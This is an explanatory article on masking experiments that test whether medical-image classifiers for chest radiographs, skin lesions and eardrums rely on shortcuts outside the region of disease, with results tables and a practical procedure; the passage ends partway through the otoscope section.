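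Filling part of a chest X-ray with black could push a classifier towards one of its diagnoses. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so a black patch might resemble a collapsed lung. Balasubramanian and Feizi found similar confusions in everyday photographs. With a black fill, the network often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for the black grouse. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the network still recognised them and appeared to rely on the background more than it did.

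### Why the edge of a mask causes trouble

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it combines neighbouring pixels. Each layer slides a small grid of weights over the image, multiplies each pixel under the grid by its weight and adds up the results. A row of weights such as −1, 0, 1 subtracts the left pixel from the right one, which detects vertical edges. On three pixels of smooth tissue with brightness 100, 102 and 104, the result is 4. If a black mask sets the first pixel to 0, the result is 104, or 26 times as large. The next layer combines these results with their neighbours, so the mask's effect spreads further into the visible part of the image.

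Balasubramanian and Feizi observed a band of strong responses inside ResNet-50 along the edge of a mask, and they suspect that edge-detecting weights caused it. Their remedy, "layer masking", needs no retraining. It applies the mask again at every layer and fills a narrow strip along the mask's border with averages of the nearest visible values to avoid a sudden step.

One experiment compared the fills by hiding more and more of each image in random order and averaging the accuracy over the whole range. With small squares, the average was 18% for black, 24% for grey and 58% for layer masking. With irregular pieces that followed the contents of the picture, it was 40%, 46% and 55%. The choice of fill therefore mattered more when the hidden squares formed a pattern, so it may matter less for a mask over the lungs. On radiographs, however, fluid around the lungs collects at their border, where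 a lung-shaped mask distorts the network's calculations.

Vision transformers, another family of networks, divide an image into square patches and can leave some out, so no fill is needed. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its original predictions when patches were left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of images that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not. The method can only remove whole patches, so it can't follow an outline exactly. The remaining patches also keep their positions, so a network retrained on the masked images could still learn the shape of the gap.

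Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in convolutional networks by removing half of the patches from images during training, much as Hase and colleagues did with words.

### Varying the size

The score from a single mask depends on exactly where the mask's border falls. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues used a series of masks instead. They started with only the lungs visible and widened the visible area in steps of 10 to 40 pixels, on images 256 pixels across. In a second series, they started with the full image and hid more and more of the lungs. At each step, they trained a model on the edited images.

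They argue that the first series should stay level if the dataset has no bias, because the lungs already contain all the evidence. In the second, they expect the same fall towards 0.5 that Bissoto and colleagues looked for in skin images. The missing lung complicates both predictions, but where the score changes can still help identify the cause. A rise over the first few pixels outside the outline suggests that the mask was cutting off lung or fluid. If the score rises only when the corners of the image appear, disease is hard to accept as the explanation, which suggests that the model is using text, markers or the edge of the X-ray field.

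### A practical procedure

1. **Decide where the disease could appear, and let the mask err in the right direction.** To hide the disease, use a generous mask, such as the wide region around the lungs and heart. To keep only the disease, use both a tight and a loose mask and report both scores.
2. **Compare the masks of sick and healthy patients.** Look at a random sample from each group, and compare the average area and position. If software discards poor masks, check that it doesn't discard more from one group.
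3. **Train a classifier on the silhouettes.** If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the outline predicts the label. Switch to a box of the same size and position in every image, large enough to cover the region in nearly all patients.
4. **Match the fill to the test.** For a retrained test, one flat colour is acceptable once the silhouettes have passed. For a fixed-model test, try at least two or three fills, and distrust any conclusion that changes with the colour.
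5. **In a fixed-model test, also put a patch of the same size somewhere harmless.** If the score falls just as far, the model may be reacting to the patch.
6. **Repeat the test with larger and smaller masks, changing both groups equally.** Then enlarge the masks of one group only, as in the Chákṣu experiment. If the score jumps, the model responds to the size of the mask, and even a plausible set of AUCs needs another explanation.

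## Masking the lungs in chest radiographs

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest radiographs and reported accuracies above 90%. Public images of infected patients were scarce, and most groups took theirs from the same collection, which Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues had put together from scientific publications and websites. These groups then added healthy or pneumonia images from older collections. One group reported 98% accuracy with 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's radiographs. A network could have scored well on that dataset by telling adults from children.

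### Recognising the collection without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify which collection a chest radiograph came from with the lungs hidden. The images came from Cohen's collection (then 144 frontal radiographs), the children's collection, and two large American ones, from the NIH and Stanford (CheXpert). The researchers shrank every image until its shorter side measured 360 pixels and blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide. On a square image, the largest mask hides 69% of the area and leaves a frame 30 pixels wide.

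The AUC was between about 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. AlexNet separated Cohen's collection from the children's collection with an AUC of 0.993, and the 98% accuracy came from these same two collections.

If all the COVID-19 images come from Cohen's collection and all the others come from elsewhere, a network can identify every COVID-19 image by recognising the collection. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. In the COVID-19 datasets, predicting the disease from the collection alone would give an AUC of 1.0. Maguolo and Nanni's result means that the published networks' scores are not evidence that the networks used the lungs, though it doesn't prove that they ignored them.

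In a second experiment, again with the lungs hidden, they trained AlexNet to separate Cohen's images from two of the other collections and tested it with negatives from the third. A fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5, because the evidence of disease is gone. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH images held out, 0.62 with CheXpert, and 0.36 or 0.42 with the children's images, depending on how they divided Cohen's images.

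An AUC of 0.36 is as far from chance as 0.64, so the network was still using a clue to each image's source, but the clue now led to the wrong answer. Doctors all over the world had contributed to Cohen's collection, so its images had little in common. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the network had probably learned to recognise the two large collections and labelled everything else COVID-19, including the unfamiliar children's images.

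They recommended that any study using Cohen's images also report how well a model can identify which source an image came from. They also pointed to a group that had trained a model on radiographs it collected itself, 250 with COVID-19 and 250 without. The model's AUC was only 0.80, but it could not have been inflated by the model recognising which collection an image came from.

### Retraining on COVIDx

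The largest of the merged datasets was COVIDx, which combined five public collections and had three labels: normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, made four edited versions of it and trained five kinds of network from the start on each. They also cropped the top 8% of the images, where text often sits. The accuracies for two of the networks were:

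| Version of the radiographs | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Only the lungs, exact outline | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Only the lungs, surrounding boxes | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Lungs hidden, exact outline | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Lungs hidden, surrounding boxes | 89.7% | 81.7% |

These accuracies weight the three labels equally, so guessing would score 33.3%. With the lungs covered by a box, ResNet-50 kept 94% of its advantage over guessing and AlexNet kept 83%.

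The source of the images explains only part of these results. With the lungs boxed out, ResNet-50 still recognised 94% of the normal images and 86% of the pneumonia images. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) examined a version of COVIDx in which nearly all the images with either label came from the same pneumonia-detection dataset. If that also holds for the version Sadre and colleagues used, ResNet-50 can't have separated normal from pneumonia by recognising the source.

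The labels are another possible explanation. Harkness and colleagues traced 4,305 of the "pneumonia" images back to their original labels and found that only 264, about 6%, had been labelled pneumonia. The rest showed fluid, masses, emphysema and other problems. The "normal" class excluded everyone with any other abnormality. The networks therefore only had to separate ill people from healthy ones, and illness can be visible outside the lungs, for example in the way a patient is positioned.

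Harkness and colleagues also trained three published COVID-19 networks on COVIDx and tested them on radiographs from hospitals in Leeds. Accuracy fell from 86–88% to 22–45%. Shortcuts probably contributed, but the task was also harder, because the Leeds images without pneumonia could show other diseases.

### Covering the lungs of trained networks

Sadre and colleagues tested the dataset, whereas Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, tested trained networks without retraining them. They trained six networks on a small dataset with COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and negatives from CheXpert, then covered the lungs in the test images with a black box. As a control, they put a black box at a random position. They also tested the networks on full images from three external datasets. One of these had 426 positive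 and 426 negative radiographs from a single hospital in Granada, all taken in the same period, so the networks could not tell positives from negatives by recognising the hospital.

| Network | Full | Random box | Lungs covered | Granada, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.510 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet-121, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.571 |
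| Small network with four convolutional layers | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.505 |
| DenseNet-121, first trained on chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.743 |
| DenseNet-121, first trained on chest X-rays and private COVID-19 images | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.772 |

DarkCovidNet, a much-cited design, scored perfectly on its own test set but close to chance on the Granada images. The four networks not pretrained on chest X-rays all kept an AUC of at least 0.76 with the lungs covered, but none exceeded 0.61 on the Granada images. The two that were pretrained on chest X-rays lost most or all of their ability to classify the images with the lungs covered, but did much better on the Granada images.

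Haynes and colleagues conclude that training on a closely related task first makes a network less likely to learn shortcuts. Their results fit this conclusion but come from only six networks, and one of the two that did well had already been trained on more than 3,000 COVID-19 images from a private collection. The other had an AUC of only 0.629 on its own test set, so its performance had little room to fall. Haynes and colleagues also write that the DenseNet that started on everyday photographs relies "almost exclusively" on features outside the lungs. This is an overstatement, because its score of 0.877 shows that it can classify images without the lungs, but it may still use them when they are visible.

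A random box is also an imperfect control because it can land partly on the lungs or on empty background. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a more closely matched control for findings on one side of the chest, which is a box of the same size mirrored across the midline wherever it fits. This method doesn't work when the original box covers both lungs.

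### Swapping the letters on the film

Masking shows that a clue lies outside the lungs but doesn't identify it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) looked for specific clues in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on Cohen's COVID-19 images and NIH negatives, a design they describe as close to "worst-case confounding". The networks' AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

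Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality marker, the letter on a radiograph that marks the left or right side. Its style differed between the two sources, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's COVID-19 score for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The score for the positive image fell from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network would still have classified it as COVID-19. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the effect was almost never as large.

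They also moved the shoulders of a negative image up into the top corners, where they tend to appear in Cohen's images. The score rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Both edits show features that can change this network's score, but each example involves only one or two patients, so they don't measure how much of the AUC came from markers or shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, whose positives and negatives came from the same Spanish region. But the networks they trained on it were no better at avoiding them, with an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the Cohen and NIH images. The negatives came from PadChest, which covers a single hospital, and the positives came from several hospitals at a later time. Maguolo and Nanni had proposed pairing Cohen's images with negatives from a more similar collection. The Spanish result suggests that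 a network can tell even closely related sources apart.

A large fall in AUC can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. AUC fell just as much for simpler networks. The fall also persisted when they counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it.

Even the external score of 0.76 may depend partly on shortcuts. Other networks, trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, worked well on images from both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can score better on both by recognising men.

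A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically usable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this.

### PadChest without the lungs

In the COVID-19 datasets, the source and the label were almost the same thing. The collection that Sourget and colleagues chose for their main experiment doesn't have that flaw, because all of PadChest comes from one hospital. They left out side views, unsuitable labels and images without a good lung mask, which reduced more than 160,000 radiographs to 93,203. They looked at five conditions:

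- atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air and shrinks
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- effusion, fluid around the lungs
- pneumonia
- pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it.

The experiment used five DenseNet-121 networks for each of the five image versions described earlier. Each network was trained on a different part of the training data, with only the last block of layers and the final classifier adjusted. Boxing out the lungs also hides most of the heart, because the heart lies between them.

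Networks trained and tested on the same version of the images did well on every condition. For effusion, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across the versions, so hiding the lungs left at least 81% of the full-image networks' advantage over guessing. The lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia, a disease of the lungs, when boxes covered the lungs and most of the area between them.

The networks trained on full images also did better on radiographs without the lungs than on radiographs showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. With only the lungs visible, cut along the exact outline, they were close to guessing or worse for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. This result is the weaker evidence of bias, because lungs on a black background look very different from a normal radiograph, and the networks failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. Networks trained on such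 images had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion, so the lungs did contain useful information.

Sourget and colleagues compared the lists of 1,024 numbers that a network computes from different versions of a radiograph just before its final prediction. On a scale where 1 means two lists have the same pattern, the similarity to the full radiograph averaged 0.90 for the version without lungs and 0.76 for the version with only the lungs. They warn against reading much into these figures, since the version without lungs also shares more pixels with the original.

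Unfamiliar input can't explain the high score on images with the lungs masked. The researchers then widened the masks in steps. For most conditions, the score fell most sharply only when the mask covered most of the image, and for pneumonia the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image. In the opposite test, which began with only the lungs visible, the researchers had to reveal a wide strip around the lungs before the score came close to the full-image result. Some of the clues therefore seem to lie just outside the lungs and others near the edge of the image.

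### What a radiologist could see

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 test images, three for each combination of condition and image version. If a doctor could still diagnose patients from images with the lungs masked, the networks' success would be less suspicious.

The resident found 2 of the 35 cases of the five conditions in the images without lungs. Both were in images where the mask followed the exact outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves in view. The resident found nothing in the images where the lungs were covered by a box.

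This is good evidence that the networks were not using the signs doctors know, but weaker evidence that the masked images contained no real signs. Unlike the networks, the resident had not trained on thousands of labelled masked radiographs. The resident was also the only participant, and found the full images difficult too, partly because the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient was not given. The direction changes how large the heart looks, so it is hard to judge whether a heart is enlarged without knowing it.

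### Legitimate information outside the lungs

A network that detects pneumonia without the lungs may have learned a shortcut, but there are more innocent explanations.

Some signs of disease lie outside an exact lung mask. An enlarged heart, for example, stays fully visible. Fluid collects at the edges of the lungs, and part of the lung lies behind the heart and the diaphragm. These are good reasons to discount the results with exact outlines. They explain the results with boxes much less well, because a box around both lungs also covers the heart and most of the places where fluid gathers. A box could still end too high if the software marked the top of the fluid as the bottom of the lung. Repeating the experiment with the wider region described in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, which extends below the lungs for this reason, would show how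 much this error affects the results.

Age and sex are also visible outside the lungs, in the bones and the shape of the body. Older people are more likely to have an enlarged heart, in PadChest and elsewhere, so estimating age can help a network predict that condition. To see how much this kind of information helps, Sourget and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, without the image. The second column below gives its AUCs on PadChest. The other columns show how networks trained on PadChest performed on 22,004 full radiographs from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection.

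| Condition | Birth year, sex and beam direction only (PadChest) | Trained on full images (ChestX-ray14) | Trained with lungs boxed out (ChestX-ray14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A model given only three facts about the patient reached an AUC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, so networks given radiographs with the lungs masked should be compared with this baseline rather than with 0.5, the AUC of guessing. The networks still beat the baseline for every condition. For pneumonia, the baseline's AUC was 0.10 above guessing and the network's was at least 0.24 above guessing, so the three facts, used in this way, explain less than half of the network's improvement over guessing.

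The baseline probably understates how well age predicts pneumonia, because a logistic regression on birth year can only model risk as rising or falling steadily with age. If pneumonia were most common in the very young and the very old, the regression would miss a pattern that a network could learn. A better test would hide the lungs and compare radiographs of sick and healthy patients of the same age and sex, taken with the same beam direction. If the AUC stayed near 0.74, something else in the image would have to be responsible.

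Even if age did explain the result, it would be of little use to a hospital, which already knows how old its patients are. A network that raises its score for every elderly patient gives the hospital no new information. Age can also be a weaker clue at another hospital with a different mix of ages. According to Rafferty and Rajan, most PadChest patients are over 65, while most ChestX-ray14 patients are between 40 and 65.

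Traces of medical care can also give a network clues to a diagnosis. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, which changes the direction of the beam. On some PadChest images, the heatmaps showed that a network used a pacemaker, along with the heart itself, to predict an enlarged heart. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a similar effect with chest drains, where a network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Such clues reflect real illness, but they depend on what doctors have already noticed and done. On other PadChest images, the heatmaps highlighted areas near the edge, and the researchers could not find a reason.

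The ChestX-ray14 results don't show which of these explanations is right. Networks trained without the lungs had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on that dataset, as one would expect if they relied on clues specific to the Spanish hospital. But they hadn't been trained on any radiographs that included the lungs, and even the networks trained on full images had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.72.

The experiment shows that PadChest labels can be predicted without the lungs, and that ordinary networks trained on PadChest can use the information that remains. In the boxed-out images, I think true signs of disease account for little of this predictability, but nobody has measured how much of the rest comes from age, traces of medical care or the X-ray machines.

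### The source is also visible inside the lungs

An obvious remedy is to mask everything outside the lungs and train only on what remains. This removes markers, shoulders and the edges of the film, but not everything that identifies the source. Dack and Dai trained a network that could tell four large collections apart almost perfectly from the lungs and heart alone, where guessing would score about 25%. They then destroyed more and more of the image to find out what the network was using.

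| What ResNet-50 saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Radiograph cropped to the lungs, upper corners blacked out | 99.3 |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 99.0 |
| Cropped radiograph, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Outlines of the organs, with no X-ray content | 88.6 |
| Map of the organs in flat colours | 86.6 |
| Cropped radiograph, every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |

Shuffling the patches destroys the anatomy but keeps the fine texture, and it hardly changed the score. Shuffling every pixel also destroys the texture, leaving little more than the mix of light and dark, yet the score was still 62.5. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture are the main clues. Accuracy was still 93.7% after the cropped radiographs were shrunk to 32 pixels across, which is far too small for most diagnoses.

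The organ outlines contain no brightness or texture, so something else in them must indicate which dataset an image came from. One clue is organ size, since the left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image. This difference could come from how closely each hospital frames the chest, or from differences between the patients.

Dack and Dai also tried to erase the signature by applying 13 random alterations during training, including noise, blur, sharpening and contrast changes. The score on cropped images fell by only one point, to 98.3, so the network had still learned to recognise the collections.

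These tests show that whenever the sick and healthy patients come from different places, a disease classifier could use a signature found both inside and outside the lungs. They don't show that a classifier does use it, because none of them involved a diagnosis. That may have happened in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, where Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying COVID-19 radiographs and still found signs of bias from the choice of database.

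The same thing could happen on a smaller scale within one hospital if its departments use different machines, as Mount Sinai's did. If PadChest's sickest patients were X-rayed on particular machines, a network could recognise the machine from the border of the image and predict pneumonia even with the lungs masked. Nobody has shown that this explains the 0.74, but masking can't rule it out, because the machine affects every pixel.

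Collecting images more carefully seems to help more than cropping them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular differences between the positive and negative images in a dataset. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three COVID-19 datasets that medical professionals had curated.

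## Masking the lesion or the eardrum in colour photographs

Radiographers take chest images from a fairly standard distance, but someone photographing a mole or an eardrum chooses the distance, framing and lighting each time, and may choose differently when something looks wrong. Traces of those choices remain in the rest of the picture after the mole or eardrum is covered, and sometimes in the size and position of the mask.

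### Hiding a skin lesion in stages

Bissoto and colleagues used dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that makes a lesion's pigment easier to see. They kept 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy (Atlas), a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive. Both sets contained melanomas and two kinds of harmless growth, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. The networks had to distinguish the melanomas from the harmless growths.

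The researchers shrank every image to 299 pixels square and made three edited versions:

1. **Lesion blacked out.** The mask follows the lesion's outline, so it hides the colours and patterns but leaves the shape.
2. **Black box.** A rectangle around the lesion hides the shape but still gives away its height and width.
3. **Large black box.** Every box is at least 250 pixels wide and high, enough to cover about 70% of the image, so it hides the size of all but the biggest lesions.

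They trained an Inception-v4 network on each version ten times and tested it on held-out images edited in the same way. In a cross-dataset test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on all the Atlas ones. They also trained and tested a network on completely black images, which gave an AUC of 0.50, as it should. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list the average AUCs:

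| Version | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Black box | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Large black box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

With the large box in place, the networks kept 58% of their advantage over guessing on ISIC and 64% on Atlas.

Most of the drop in performance came at the first step. Hiding the outline too lowered the score by only 0.002 on ISIC and 0.010 on Atlas, less than the usual variation between repeats. These small drops give little support to Bissoto and colleagues' conclusion, which they based on this step, that the border is an essential feature.

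They also trained and tested networks on Atlas alone, where each case has a grade for how hard it is to diagnose. The masks lowered performance on the easy and medium cases but had almost no effect on the hard ones, probably because the networks had never learned the clinical signs in those cases.

In another experiment, the researchers gave networks a map of the patterns dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and globules, in place of the photograph. These networks did worse than those given only the skin around a black box. Adding the map to the full photograph didn't improve the results. The maps show where a pattern is but not whether it looks regular, so this is only weak evidence that the networks don't use such patterns.

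### The comparison with dermatologists

The paper became known for comparing its networks with dermatologists. The networks reached an AUC of 0.71 on ISIC with the whole lesion masked. In an earlier study, 157 German dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67 when they judged 100 unmasked dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, 20 of melanomas and 80 of moles.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups judged different images and an AUC depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. In the same paper, the 7-point checklist, which adds up points for the patterns experts have recorded in a lesion, had an AUC of 0.917 on Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.917 and 0.67 to Atlas being a teaching collection, with many cases probably hand-picked as clear examples. A network that scores above 0.67 on Atlas has therefore not outperformed the dermatologists in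 any useful sense.

On ISIC the sources match more closely, but only the networks' test images included seborrhoeic keratoses. The benchmark had only 20 melanomas, so a different selection of images could have changed its AUC by more than the 0.04 difference between the two results. The networks had also trained on about 1,800 labelled images from the collection they were tested on, so they could learn patterns specific to that collection.

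The comparison with guessing doesn't have these problems, and 0.71 is well above 0.5.

### What a black box still reveals

The large box doesn't hide everything about the lesion. A very big lesion needs a box wider than 250 pixels. The box also sits over the centre of the lesion, so its position shows where the lesion was.

In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well lesion size alone predicts melanoma. Instead of a neural network, they used the fraction of the image that the lesion covers as the melanoma score. On 10,426 ISIC images, this gave an AUC of 0.72. The area of a box around the lesion gave the same AUC, and the area of a box covering at least 70% of the image gave 0.62. On 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena, the three AUCs were 0.70, 0.69 and 0.65.

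A network can therefore beat guessing by measuring the black rectangle. An experiment from the 2020 paper helps to show how much of the 0.71 could have come from this. Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background of every image with the average of the training images, so that all the backgrounds were identical, and trained new networks. The AUCs on ISIC were:

| What stands in the foreground | Real background | Average background |
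|---|---|---|
| The lesion itself | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black silhouette | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Large black box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the bottom right cell, the images differ only in the size and position of the box. The AUC there is 0.598, close to the 0.62 that Bolelli and colleagues got from box area. This means the box alone gives a little under half of the advantage over guessing that the networks had with the large box and real skin. The rest must depend on something in the strip of background. When the researchers tested on Atlas, the box alone gave about two thirds of the advantage.

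Whether size counts as a shortcut is debatable. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, and doctors take diameter into account. But the fraction of the picture a lesion fills also depends on the magnification, and few of the images include a ruler. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that malignant lesions fill more of the frame partly because they are hard to fit into it. The clue also worked in Modena, so it isn't specific to one archive, but it could fail in a clinic that uses a different magnification.

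Bolelli and colleagues conclude that the masking experiments don't prove the ISIC images are biased. They are right that the 2019 experiment did not separate size from other clues. But their own measurements don't explain the drop from 0.711 to 0.598 when the real background is removed, and that drop is the better evidence that the background contains a clue of its own.

They also found that networks can perform about as well without information about lesion size. They cropped or padded each image until the lesion filled 80% of it, then retrained the networks. The AUC went from 0.967 to 0.972 for an EfficientNet-B3 network and from 0.957 to 0.955 for a ResNet-152 network.

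### Masks that keep the lesion's shape

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection to the boxes in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*. They argued that a mask should preserve a lesion's shape because shape is important in diagnosis. This partly misses the purpose of the boxes, which was to remove the shape and see what remained. The first of the three masks in the 2019 experiment had already kept the outline.

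Trivedi and colleagues ran their own experiment on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 skin images. To find the lesion, they converted each photograph to grey and used an algorithm to choose the brightness level that best separates dark from light areas. They then removed hairs and specks from the mask and widened it by various amounts. A VGG16 network classified 82.2% of the full photographs correctly. On the silhouettes alone, its accuracy was 80.88% with all four mask settings, including an extreme one. On photographs combined with a mask, it was between 80.06% and 81.7%. The team took the similar accuracies as strong evidence that the networks relied on misleading clues.

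A simpler explanation is that the networks had learned very little. About 8,060 of the HAM10000 images show types of lesion that are usually counted as benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would be right about 80.5% of the time. If the network gave the same answer for every silhouette, we would expect four identical accuracies like the 80.88% reported. An AUC would have shown whether this was happening, because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, but the researchers reported only accuracy.

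Silhouettes contain useful information. Networks that Bolelli and colleagues trained on silhouettes alone had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on ISIC images, and about 0.70 on the Modena images. But these AUCs overstate how well the networks would work in practice. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the network with an AUC of 0.80 detected fewer than 7% of the melanomas. With the threshold lowered to about 0.06, it detected 85%, but it also misclassified nearly half of the other lesions as melanoma.

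### Looking for the clue and trying to remove it

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried to identify the clue in the background. They labelled all 3,466 ISIC and Atlas images by hand for seven kinds of artefact, such as dark corners, hair, rulers and ink. None correlated strongly with malignancy, but networks could easily detect the artefacts even with 90% of the image covered. On ISIC, the AUC for detecting a ruler in the uncovered part was 0.88.

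They considered two explanations. A network might combine many weak clues into a strong one, or it might respond to differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. They thought the second was more likely but did not test it.

They then tried to stop networks from using the seven artefacts, with a published method called Learning Not To Learn. The method trains small additional classifiers to detect each artefact from the network's internal features, while adjusting those features to make the artefacts harder to detect. The main classifier continues to learn the diagnosis from the same features. If the method works, the features remain useful for diagnosis but can no longer be used to detect artefacts such as rulers.

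To test the result, they built a "trap set". They chose training images in which the artefacts predicted the diagnosis more strongly than usual, and test images in which the relationship was reversed. A network that relies on artefacts should do badly on the test images.

| ResNet-18 network | Trap set | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 |
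| Learning Not To Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 |

On the trap set, the method raised the AUC from slightly below chance to about chance. The average background did better there but slightly worse on Atlas. The researchers also applied the method to a larger network, ResNet-152, but gave no result for that network with ordinary training, so the method's effect on it is unknown. They concluded that methods of this kind were not ready to solve the problem.

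The trap set exaggerates the link between artefacts and diagnosis. It shows that networks will learn from artefacts that strongly predict the diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary ISIC images relies on them.

In *Artifact-based domain generalization of skin lesion models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues reached the more encouraging conclusion that changes to both training and testing can make models more robust to known biases. This doesn't solve the problem of the invisible equipment differences from the 2020 paper, because researchers must identify a bias before a method can remove it.

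### Hiding the border of the picture

Hiding the background should show how much networks rely on any clues it contains. In *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2020) trained separate VGG16 networks on full and masked versions of 7,818 ISIC images of melanomas and moles. The AUC was 0.948 on full images, 0.937 when a black frame hid the outer 30% of the picture, and 0.930 when everything except the lesion and a narrow rim of skin was hidden. With only the lesion and rim visible, the networks therefore kept 96% of their advantage over guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

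Nunnari and colleagues took the small drop as confirmation of a bias at the border, but it could also have come from losing part of the lesion, since big lesions extend under the frame. A network can classify these images almost as well without the border, so any clue there mostly repeats information in the lesion. This doesn't tell us whether networks trained on full images use the border.

Nunnari and colleagues made heatmaps of the areas that influenced the networks. With the black frame in place, their software classed the highlighted area as "border" for 6,024 of the 6,026 moles that the networks identified correctly, although the border contained only black pixels.

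### Covering the eardrum

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test, also with retrained networks, on photographs taken through an otoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into the ear. The networks had to separate normal ears from abnormal ones in three public collections. The abnormal images differed a good deal between collections. Those in the Ohio collection all showed effusion, which is fluid behind the eardrum, while those in the Chile and Türkiye collections also included ears blocked by wax.

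The "extent" of the black ellipse over the eardrum is the ratio of its dimensions to those of the image, so an ellipse with an extent of 0.9 covers about 64% of the picture, and one with an extent of 1.0 covers about 79% and leaves little more than the corners. The researchers trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and two vision transformers at each extent. The AUCs for one of the transformers, ViT-B-16-384, were:

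| Trained on | Extent of mask | Chile | Ohio | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Chile | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Chile | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Ohio | 0 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Ohio | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Ohio | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Türkiye | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Türkiye | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

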